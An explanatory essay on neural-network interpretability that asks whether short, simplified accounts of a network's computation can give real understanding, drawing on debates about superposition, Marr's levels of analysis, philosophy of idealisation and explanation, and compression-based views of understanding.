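# Understanding a neural network through simplified accounts instead of inspecting every component

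## Background: networks that can be read in full and are still not understood

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large collection of numbers that an automatic training procedure sets, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Neural networks recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but people still do not know how most networks do what they do. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out.

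Much interpretability research tries to identify a network's internal parts and describe what each one does. This is slow because a large network has an enormous number of parts. An alternative is to look for a short, simplified account of the whole computation, much as an economist explains a market through supply and demand without following every shopper. Researchers disagree about whether such an account can help people understand a network or would only make them feel that they do.

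### What the numbers are

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in a series of layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the network's output. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

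For concreteness, take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and three neurons. Two neurons in the first layer compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; a - b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; b - a)$$

and the output neuron adds $h_1$ and $h_2$. The six weights are 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Inputs of 5 and 3 give activations of 2 and 0 and an output of 2; swapping the inputs swaps the activations and leaves the output alone. After a few more tries it becomes clear that the network computes the distance between two numbers. That is a complete and correct account of it in one short phrase, though a person has to work it out, since none of the six weights has anything to do with distance by itself.

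Large language models, the networks that process text, have billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, most of which are weights. Nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains that developers therefore begin with random values and train the network to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. Developers design this training process but, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out, they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Nobody wrote these mechanisms, so there are no author's notes to consult, as there might be for an old piece of software.

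### Why complete access is not enough

Interpretability is unusual among the sciences because researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and alter any part of it at any moment, yet still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. Even with that knowledge and control, the physicist would not have a theory of the weather.

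In one sense, a researcher can always explain a network's output for a given input by writing out every multiplication and addition that leads to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. But it is close to useless, because for a large network it runs to billions of steps and covers only one input.

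Quanta Magazine makes the related point that knowing all of a network's parameters and activations is little help in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt. Running the network gives the exact response, but it doesn't explain that response, and nobody can run the network on everything people will ever type. Researchers still need a way to get from the numbers to the behaviour that is shorter than the computation itself.

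Researchers can learn more from experiments than from reading the network. They can record the activations of some components while the network processes one prompt, insert them while it processes another, and observe what changes. They have used this technique to find where a language model stores particular facts, but the results are often strange. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which strong evidence places a concept in one part of a network, yet changing a different part alters the network's knowledge of it. In other cases, researchers switched off a component and others changed their behaviour to take over its function, so a component can do important work even when switching it off has little effect.

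### Neurons, features and circuits

Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, layers, and attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) are not the natural units of a network, even though designers build networks from them. Single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

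Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. It often corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. A layer of a thousand neurons produces a thousand numbers, which define a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. A feature may correspond to a single neuron, but it doesn't have to.

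The leading explanation of polysemanticity has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are *almost* at right angles. A network that gives each feature one of these directions can represent more features, but they interfere somewhat when several are active together. If networks do this, studying neurons individually is a poor approach, and researchers must first separate the features. They usually do so by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

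This account is now in dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own best evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped establish the older view, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. On this view, most apparent mixtures arise from a neuron gradually extending what it detects. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact share depends on what counts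 as one thing.

The essay had a mixed reception. According to the news site Newsroom America, in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the leading networks' inner workings. Linda Linsefors takes a position in between in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

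The outcome of this heated argument may matter less than it seems for whether a short account is possible. If Cammarata is right, an inventory of neurons would be readable but still long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open networks by keeping only the most active neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), setting the rest to zero, and counting how many had to stay for the predictions to remain almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest network to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

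Features and neurons work together in circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a small part of the network's graph, in which neurons are points and weights are the lines between them. InceptionV1, for example, detects cars by combining its detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies.

### Marr's three levels

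Describing a machine's parts, however well, is only one way to describe the machine. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be analyzed at three levels. To see what they are, suppose somebody types 27 + 15 into a pocket calculator.

At the level of the task, which Marr called computational, the calculator adds. The account at this level consists of the laws of addition: adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the numbers makes no difference. Marr's own example was a cash register, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that a shopper's total does not depend on the order in which the items are rung up.

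The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents the numbers and what steps it takes. A calculator might store decimal digits, add 7 and 5 to get 12, write down the 2, carry the 1, and then add 2, 1 and 1 to get 4, which gives 42. The implementation level describes the wires and transistors.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Another calculator could convert both numbers to binary first and still show 42, and a child with a pencil can carry out the decimal procedure without transistors. Two calculators that agree on every sum may therefore use different algorithms, and comparing their answers won't reveal the difference. Different questions also belong to different levels. A wiring diagram won't help explain why 15 + 27 gives the same total as 27 + 15, but it is useful for finding out why the machine stopped working in the rain.

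Analyzing a network's task can predict some of its behavior without anyone looking inside it. Ku and colleagues describe how Thomas McCoy and others did this using only the training objective. A network trained to predict text should be more accurate when the right answer is a common piece of text, even when that should make no difference. OpenAI's GPT-4 showed this pattern when it had to count the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97 percent if the answer was 30 and only 17 percent if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

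The algorithm is harder to find, and guesses based on how people solve a problem can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that researchers trained on modular addition, where 9 + 5 makes 2, as on a twelve-hour clock. A person might well solve such problems by carrying digits, but the network used a method built on sines and cosines (a Fourier transform), which researchers recognised only after the fact.

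By contrast, people know essentially everything about the implementation, which consists of multiplications of large tables of numbers on computer chips. The difficulty with Marr's scheme is getting from the implementation to the algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) observes that without some interpretation, a researcher can only call the activations the "representations" and the whole run of the network the "algorithm", which is accurate but explains nothing. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" for language models, because researchers have to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and justify that choice.

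### Two meanings of "model-level"

Researchers sometimes ask for "model-level" explanations, a phrase that can mean two things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to separate the network from the software around it. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token. A *system* is the program that uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It may also search the web, run code or combine several networks. When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the network may have returned identical probabilities both times, and the answers may differ only because the program picked tokens at random. A model-level explanation in this sense covers the probabilities but not the random choice. This is a limitation because people deal with systems, and a group of interacting AI agents may do things that nobody would expect from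 studying one network.

"Model-level" can also describe an account of the computation as a whole rather than a list of its parts. A description can fit one meaning without fitting the other. A catalogue of every neuron covers only the network but doesn't explain the computation as a whole, while "this assistant looks things up before it answers" summarizes a system that includes parts outside the network.

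An account of a whole network can be long or short. For the clock-arithmetic network, the longest is a full inventory that lists every weight and describes what each neuron does. A circuit-level account is shorter and identifies which components turn the two numbers into sines and cosines and which components combine them. A high-level model, which is a simplified description with far fewer variables than the network has, is shorter still. In this case, the model turns each number into an angle on a dial, adds the angles, and reads off the result. It leaves out the fact that the actual network uses several dials that turn at different rates. The shortest account is a single sentence, "it adds numbers the way a clock adds hours". This is true, but it describes only the task and would apply equally to a network that did the task by carrying digits.

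The right point on this range depends on what the account is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". Someone who must guarantee that a network never does a certain thing needs a more precise account than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

An account of any length can also be persuasive but wrong. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found, using the standard analysis at the time, that parts of its brain predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn of the same problem in AI, where several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can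 produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they contain no learned mechanism to explain.

Researchers disagree about whether a simplified account of a network's computation can give real understanding or whether understanding requires examining the internal parts one by one. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued that no short account of a capable network exists. Researchers who favour a pragmatic approach over the more ambitious aim of complete reverse engineering often hold that short accounts suffice for most purposes. A third view is that a short account gives understanding only if somebody has checked it against the parts and found that its steps, as well as its outputs, match those of the network.

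## What it takes to understand a network

Whether a short account of a network can give real understanding depends on what counts as understanding, which people who work on AI don't agree on. Lawyers and ethicists demand that people understand AI systems, for the sake of fairness and legal liability, and computer scientists present new methods as aids to understanding. Speith and colleagues (2024) call the lack of clarity about what the word means in AI a roadblock to progress.

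Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, builds a definition of understanding from recent philosophy of science. A person understands why something happens if they grasp an explanation of it that contains information about causal patterns, which are regularities in how one thing changes when somebody alters another and holds the rest fixed. Grasping the explanation means accepting it and being able to use that information. Fleisher offers this as one sufficient route to understanding and allows that there may be others.

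The philosophers Fleisher draws on explain the metaphor of "grasping" as a set of abilities. For Alison Hills, these include following an explanation, giving one, and doing both in similar cases. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik stress knowing how to use the information. On this account, understanding a network means being able to predict its output in new cases, say what would happen if something were different, intervene with the intended effect, and give reasons for what it does.

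The six-weight network that computes the distance between two numbers, *a* and *b*, shows that a short account can give a person some of these abilities without the others. Somebody who knows only that the network computes a distance can predict that 100 and 40 will give 60, and that adding 7 to both inputs won't change the output. But they won't know from this how to make the network report only how far *b* exceeds *a*. They could do that by switching off the neuron that computes *a* − *b*. This fits the view, which Fleisher finds is widely shared, that understanding comes in degrees. A layperson who learns that heat and drought make wildfires more frequent understands something about wildfires, though much less than a climate scientist does.

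### Things that resemble understanding

A person can know many facts about a network without having these abilities, since even a complete record of its arithmetic explains very little. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) warns against the "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of thinking that phrases such as "it just predicts the next token" or "it just multiplies matrices" settle anything about the mechanism.

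Being able to use a network well is also different from understanding it. A programmer may have learned through months of trial and error which prompts get good code out of a chatbot without knowing why they work. Success at a task can also have more than one source, and Millière and Buckner give an example in which a network took the test. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard stories that test whether a reader can follow somebody else's false belief. Its performance dropped significantly when another researcher made small changes to the stories that kept the false belief in place. For the same reason, a test of whether a person understands a network should use unfamiliar cases.

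According to Fleisher, philosophers agree that understanding is more than an "aha!" feeling, and an example from interpretability shows why. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and explained the same network. Both explanations appeared valid, but their mechanisms contradicted each other, so at most one can be right, even if both are satisfying to read.

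Trusting a reliable oracle isn't understanding either. In their earlier paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to a prophecy. A person may have excellent reasons to believe a prophecy, such as the oracle's track record, but those reasons have nothing to do with its content.

### Three test cases

Somebody who had memorised every weight of a large language model and never made arithmetic errors could, given enough time, work out the network's response to any prompt. They could also work out the effect of changing any weight by redoing the sums. This arguably passes the first two tests, so there is some case for saying they understand the network. But they can do this only by running the network by hand. To stop it giving legal advice, they would have to try changes until one worked, and they could explain its answers only by giving the sums. Scale is part of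 the problem, since anyone who memorises the six weights of the distance network will probably see what it does within a few minutes. One explanation is that the person who memorised the language model has compressed nothing, though compression is not the same as understanding.

Suppose someone can predict a network's outputs perfectly but can't explain them. This person can handle new inputs and "what if" questions about the input, since a changed input is just another input, but can't predict what happens when somebody alters the network. If we stipulate that the ability also covers every possible alteration, the only thing the person still can't do is give reasons. That inability matters on Fleisher's definition, because the person has no explanation to accept. It also matters in practice, because nobody else can check the predictions in advance or learn to make them, and nobody, including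 the predictor, can tell where the ability will fail.

A mechanic who understands an engine but knows nothing about its molecules passes all four tests. The mechanic can predict that a car with a dead spark plug will run badly, say what a blocked fuel line would do, fix both and explain the repair. Explaining why one fuel ignites sooner than another may take a chemist. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe these levels of explanation as mechanisms nested within mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a brain cell as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other.

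A mechanic can understand an engine without going near its lowest level of detail, but still knows parts such as plugs, pistons and valves. The comparison to a mechanic therefore gives only limited support to the people who often use it to argue that nobody needs to go through a network part by part. Engineers also designed an engine's parts to have separate jobs, whereas researchers have to discover whether a network has anything comparable.

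### False accounts that help

A short account of a network will almost always be false in places. Many philosophers of science think it can still give understanding, because scientists rely on false simplifications all the time. Philosophers call a deliberate simplification of this kind an idealisation.

Their favourite example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount of gas *n*, with *R* a constant. The theory behind the law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up practically no space and do not attract one another. As Elgin says, there are no such molecules. Yet the law predicts how most gases behave under ordinary conditions, and students who learn it seem to understand gases better than before.

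Potochnik's favourite case is a less accurate explanation, of why vampire bats share food. The bats must feed every night, and one that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by treating it as a repeated game between two players, in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The calculation assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Potochnik holds that these false assumptions make the pattern visible among everything else that affects a bat's life.

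According to a summary in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, Henk de Regt thinks understanding depends on context and on the skills of the person trying to understand, and doesn't require the theory to be true. He and Dennis Dieks call a theory intelligible if people can understand the theory itself. A fully accurate description of an economy would fail that test, so it wouldn't help anyone understand a recession.

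Fleisher applies all this to AI, particularly to LIME, a widely used method for explaining single decisions. Suppose a network turns down a loan application. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's decision on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. This sum is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to reproduce the network's outputs. Its largest weights serve as the explanation, for example that the debt was too high and the income too low.

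Critics call this rationalisation. As Fleisher reconstructs their argument, the surrogate computes a different function from the network's and sometimes gives different answers. They conclude that LIME gives no significant understanding, because an explanation with both faults probably gives none. Fleisher agrees that the surrogate has both faults but rejects the claim that such an explanation probably gives no significant understanding, because the ideal gas law has the same faults and still gives understanding. LIME also has what Fleisher regards as the typical benefits of idealisation. It is simple enough to follow, marks some inputs as irrelevant by setting their influence to zero, and directs attention to the patterns an applicant cares about, such as whether slightly more income would have changed the decision.

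This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a false explanation can't *in principle* give understanding, but it doesn't establish that LIME's explanations do. Fleisher acknowledges this and notes that LIME and a rival method called SHAP sometimes rank different inputs as most important for the same decision. He says researchers should judge surrogates by the same standards as other scientific models, including how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases.

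### The evidence that links an account to its subject

Emily Sullivan thinks that evidence of this kind matters more than whether anyone can see inside the model. Her paper *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) begins with a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of counter sit on a board. Any counter with fewer than 30 percent of its own kind among its neighbours moves to the nearest free square, and this repeats until no counter has to move. The board ends up segregated, although the rule doesn't require most of a counter's neighbours to be its own kind.

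People can learn from Schelling's model of segregation without knowing what programming language someone used to run it, or whether they used a computer at all (Schelling used coins on a checkerboard). But the model alone shows only how segregation *could* arise. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers need evidence that people move house for the reasons the model assumes, and they gathered some only years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

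Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions and improved accuracy by 15 percent. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. A second network detects skin cancer from photographs. Medicine already has extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance to disease. A third guesses people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, even though many of the cues it used came from grooming and photographic fashion. Sullivan concludes that the skin-cancer network gives the most understanding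 and the dating-site network the least, and that opacity can't explain the difference because it is about the same in all three.

The comparison is only partly persuasive, because somebody had to find out that the third network was relying on grooming before they could tell how weak the link was, and that is knowledge about the network. Sullivan's argument allows for this. It requires some general idea of how a network works, which developers can get from tools that highlight the important regions of an image, and it would not apply if people knew only the network's inputs and outputs. If understanding a disease means explaining why certain signs go with it, and the network has found signs that no doctor knew of, people may need to know much more about what it found.

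Sullivan makes this claim about using a network to understand the *world*, and grants that opacity can stop people from understanding the network itself. Still, a simplified account of a network also needs evidence that links it to the network. Such evidence should be easier to get than Schelling's, because researchers can experiment on a network as often as they like.

### How to tell whether an omission matters

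In a later paper, *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) asks what that evidence would look like. Sullivan criticises Fleisher for showing only that LIME is meant to idealise, without checking whether it succeeds. The standard comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the thing it explains.

The ideal gas law passes. Physicists can put back what it leaves out by adding a series of corrections:

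$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. The term with *B* covers interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with *C* covers groups of three, and so on. When the gas is thin, $n/V$ is small and the corrections almost vanish, which shows that the interactions have a negligible effect. At high pressure the corrections become significant, and physicists use another equation.

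In 2021, a Dutch health institute ran into trouble with a simplified simulation of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the simulation assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the assumption. The distance limit mattered because the question was who was polluting. The same shortcut might have been harmless in a study of the air beside a motorway.

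That dependence on the question helps resolve Potochnik's bat example, which seems to break Strevens's rule because a population's size and way of reproducing do affect evolution. Both matter a lot to how fast sharing will spread through a particular colony, but much less to whether returning favours could be beneficial at all, which is what the game is meant to explain. So the objection seems right if it is amended to say that an idealisation helps only when what it omits makes no difference to the question asked.

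For AI, Sullivan turns the standard into tests that somebody could run. Write $b(x)$ for the network's decision on input $x$ and $e(x)$ for the surrogate's. The first test is that they agree everywhere:

$$b(x) = e(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

This is the strictest form of behavioural faithfulness, and existing methods don't achieve it. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85 percent agreement with the network, and LIME often scored lower. Even a surrogate that always agreed with the network might reach its answers for different reasons.

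The second test, elimination, looks at those reasons. Let $X$ be all the features of an input and $I$ the ones that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features should leave the decision as it was:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subset I$$

If an explanation of the loan decision gives no weight to the applicant's postcode, for example, the network should reach the same decision without the postcode. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied exactly this elimination test. Some explanations would probably fail it, because researchers have built networks for which LIME and SHAP do not reveal the most important feature, which could well be race or sex. A surrogate can agree with such a network nearly all the time and still fail the elimination test, so Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to pass tests of both agreement and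 elimination.

A weaker option is to require that either test hold with some minimum probability. That might be enough for an engineer looking for common faults, but it would do little for an applicant who wants the actual reason for a refusal and gets the most probable one. None of these tests examines the network's internal steps, so a claim about those steps needs further evidence.

### Understood in what respect, and how precisely?

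The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, structural transparency means knowing how the code implements it, and run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (Sullivan, 2022) lists the corresponding kinds of opacity.

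Computing a factorial, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, shows the difference between the first two kinds of transparency. A climate scientist whose simulation uses factorials can know the rule for computing them without knowing which of several ways the programmer coded it. Run transparency would help if the rule and the code were both correct but a faulty chip returned 25 instead of 24. With a neural network, people usually have more run transparency than either of the other kinds, although Creel's scheme would lead one to expect them to lack it. They can record every number in a run and read all of the code, but they don't know the learned algorithm, so they can't say how the weights carry it out.

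The kind of understanding a person needs depends on what they are trying to do. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers who want to control a network's outputs may need to divide it up differently from researchers who want to detect deception, and that neither division has to be the true one. Sullivan argues that a greater risk of harm from a mistake calls for more transparency and stronger outside checks, even when researchers' interests stay the same.

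Anyone explaining a network must also choose how precise to be, and Vaintrob's *Dmitry's Koan* shows that this choice is easy to overlook. Developers score a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A crude table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three, which runs on a home computer, accounts for almost all of the difference in loss between a network with random weights and a large trained one, such as one of the bigger versions of Meta's Llama. The table clearly doesn't explain Llama, because it predicts text worse than even very small and old language models do, and most of what people value in Llama lies in the last small part of the improvement. At the other extreme, total precision would require explaining every bit of noise that the network picked up in training.

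Explaining only what helps the network perform would still require too much. Vaintrob notes that a network that reads handwritten digits may need only a tenth of its parameters for the general skill, which leaves the rest free to memorise confusing examples. Each memorised example improves the score a little, so each would need its own explanation. Counting only what helps on *new* data excludes most memorised examples, but not all. If fans have posted a quotation from an obscure novel a few dozen times, it will probably appear in both the training and test data, and a circuit that stores it will look like general knowledge.

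Vaintrob proposes choosing and stating a level of precision. Researchers would search randomly among weights close to the trained ones for a version of the network with a chosen, somewhat worse loss. Narrow tricks should disappear before general mechanisms. An explanation that holds for the degraded version captures the network at that level of precision. Researchers could then say, for example, that their account of a new network is as good as a network from several generations earlier, which Vaintrob would consider a triumph. Vaintrob concedes that loss may be a poor measure of precision.

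The choice of metric can flatter an explanation too. Researchers often replace part of a network with a simplified copy and report the "loss recovered", which compares the damage with what happens when they set that part to zero. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 3, switching the part off raises it to 10, and the copy gives 3.35. The copy has then recovered

$$\frac{10 - 3.35}{10 - 3} = 95\%$$

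of the loss. That sounds excellent, but only because switching the part off was a disaster. A comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of research notes, describes this measure as "really quite wonky" and favours asking how much less computing power would have been enough to train a network with the worse loss. By that measure, a copy that recovers 95 percent may have lost a large part of what the training paid for.

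## Compression, and when it amounts to understanding

Many people in information theory and AI hold that understanding something is the same as compressing it, which would explain why memorising a network's weights gives so little understanding. If they are right, the best account of a network is the shortest accurate one, and researchers could measure their progress by counting the bits in their accounts.

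### Counting the bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low complexity, because a program of a few words can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

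Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, since no procedure finds the shortest program for every piece of data. Somebody who has a short program knows that the complexity is at most that program's length, but usually can't rule out a shorter one. In practice, people pick a family of descriptions and look for the shortest in that family. The usual tool is a two-part code, which states a model $M$ and then whatever the model fails to predict about the data $D$:

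$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

Here $L$ is description length, the number of bits needed to state something. If the model assigns probabilities, an outcome with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to state. A certain outcome takes zero bits, the result of a fair coin toss takes one, and an outcome with a 1-in-1,024 chance takes ten. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total description length.

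For concreteness, take addition modulo 113, which is addition on a clock with 113 hours. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and so takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, which makes about 87,000 bits for the table. This line of Python prints all of it:

`print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])`

The line has 58 characters, or 464 bits at 8 bits each, and it predicts every entry. Suppose someone changes 100 entries at random. Each correction takes about 13.6 bits to locate the entry and 6.8 to give its value, so the rule and the corrections together take about 2,500 bits, still far fewer than listing the whole table would take. Adding corrections stops saving bits only when about 4,200 entries, a third of the table, break the rule.

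The rule compresses the *function*, the pairing of inputs with outputs. It doesn't show how a particular network computes that function, because it fits a network that stores all 12,769 answers just as well as one that uses sines and cosines. If we want to describe the network itself, $D$ has to be its weights, or its activations on some set of inputs, and the 464-bit rule then leaves almost all of $D$ in the residual. Saying that a network has a short description therefore means little unless we specify what is being described.

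Descriptions can also be short in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate description length and Kolmogorov complexity from parsimony, which counts the entities that an explanation posits. They warn that parsimony can mislead because it counts a very complicated entity the same as a very simple one. An account of a chatbot that posits a single "planning module" is parsimonious, but everything difficult to explain is inside that module.

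### The case for saying they are the same

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin equates understanding with compression: "understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" Queloz and Beckmann explain in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) that this idea appeals to people in AI partly because prediction and compression are interchangeable. Anything that predicts the next symbol can be used to compress data by giving likely symbols short codes, and any compressor can be turned into a predictor. Ilya Sutskever, one of the main developers of today's language models, argues that good prediction requires more than surface patterns. In his example, a network that reliably predicts the ending of a detective story needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives, because guessing "the butler" every time won't work.

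Philosophers gave the idea little attention until Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, defended a version of it. Wilkenfeld starts with students cramming for a logic exam. A student may have memorised a proof of twenty or thirty steps that the teacher couldn't recite, but the teacher can rebuild it from a few basic facts and methods. On this account, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. Which information is useful depends on the context; for example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't help a student pass the exam.

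The account implies, plausibly, that someone who can only run a network doesn't understand it well. Wilkenfeld says the same of a scientist who knows only which button starts a simulation, because the computer generates the results.

Wilkenfeld's account has an odder consequence for noisy data. Suppose that 22 measurements follow a simple curve with some random error, and that a much more complicated curve fits them better. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve gives more understanding to somebody who cares only about those 22 points. Somebody who cares about future measurements should prefer the simple one. A researcher who explains how a network answered a fixed list of test prompts must likewise choose between the explanation that best fits those prompts and a simpler one that may also hold for new prompts.

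In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) asks a related question about when a pattern is really there. He imagines a picture of 900 dots, printed in alternating runs of ten black and ten white so that it shows five black squares. A computer then flips some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, and Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than that list, whether or not anybody ever finds that description.

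The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If a fraction $p$ of the dots is wrong, an efficient code for the errors needs about $900 \times H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

That comes to 73 bits with 1 percent of the dots wrong, 422 with 10 percent and 730 with 25 percent. With half of them wrong, it is the full 900 bits and the pattern is gone. Dennett also rules out naming the picture "F" and sending a single letter, because a naming scheme that covers every possible picture of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long. Likewise, "Llama" is a short description of a network only for somebody who already has a copy.

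Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett's Jones sees black bars and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated rule that also predicts some of those errors. If they bet on the next dot, both get rich, and Jones may get richer because his simpler rule lets him bet faster. By this standard, a rough high-level model and a detailed circuit can both describe real patterns in the same network.

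Dennett's best example for neural networks is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Everything about it is visible, as with a network's weights. In principle, somebody could build a computer out of about ten trillion cells and have it play chess. Anyone who recognised it as a chess computer could predict its next move by thinking about chess, with some risk of error, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

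Compressibility is a test of whether a pattern exists. It doesn't follow that whoever holds the short description understands the data. Nor does it follow that a capable network has a description short enough to be useful, and some researchers deny that it does. The philosopher James McAllister notes that Dennett wanted a real pattern to be projectable as well as compressible, meaning that it carries over to cases nobody has seen yet.

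### Three compressions that explain little

The ZIP file format is a problem for the view that compression amounts to understanding. Zipping a file of weights shrinks it without losing any data, and probably by more than any current interpretability method could, but nobody would say that this interprets the network. The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* credits the objection to a user called jake_mendel.

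One commenter on the post suspects that the saving arises because weights roughly follow a bell curve, and the standard way of storing numbers wastes space on such values. The commenter suggests zipping random numbers from a bell curve, arranged like the weights, to see whether they shrink by the same amount. If they do, the saving doesn't come from structure that training produced. Another commenter points out structure that ZIP is likely to miss. The four weights 0.588, −0.809, 0.809 and 0.588, arranged in a square, are a rotation by 54 degrees (the comment has 36, which looks like a slip), so a single angle could replace all four. ZIP looks for repeated strings and common symbols, so it can't use this geometric relationship.

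Queloz and Beckmann's own hard case comes from astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler compressed the records into three laws. A stenographer could have compressed them too, by abbreviating recurring terms. That shorthand might work well on another book in the same notation, but it wouldn't help anyone work out where Venus would be next month, as Kepler's laws did.

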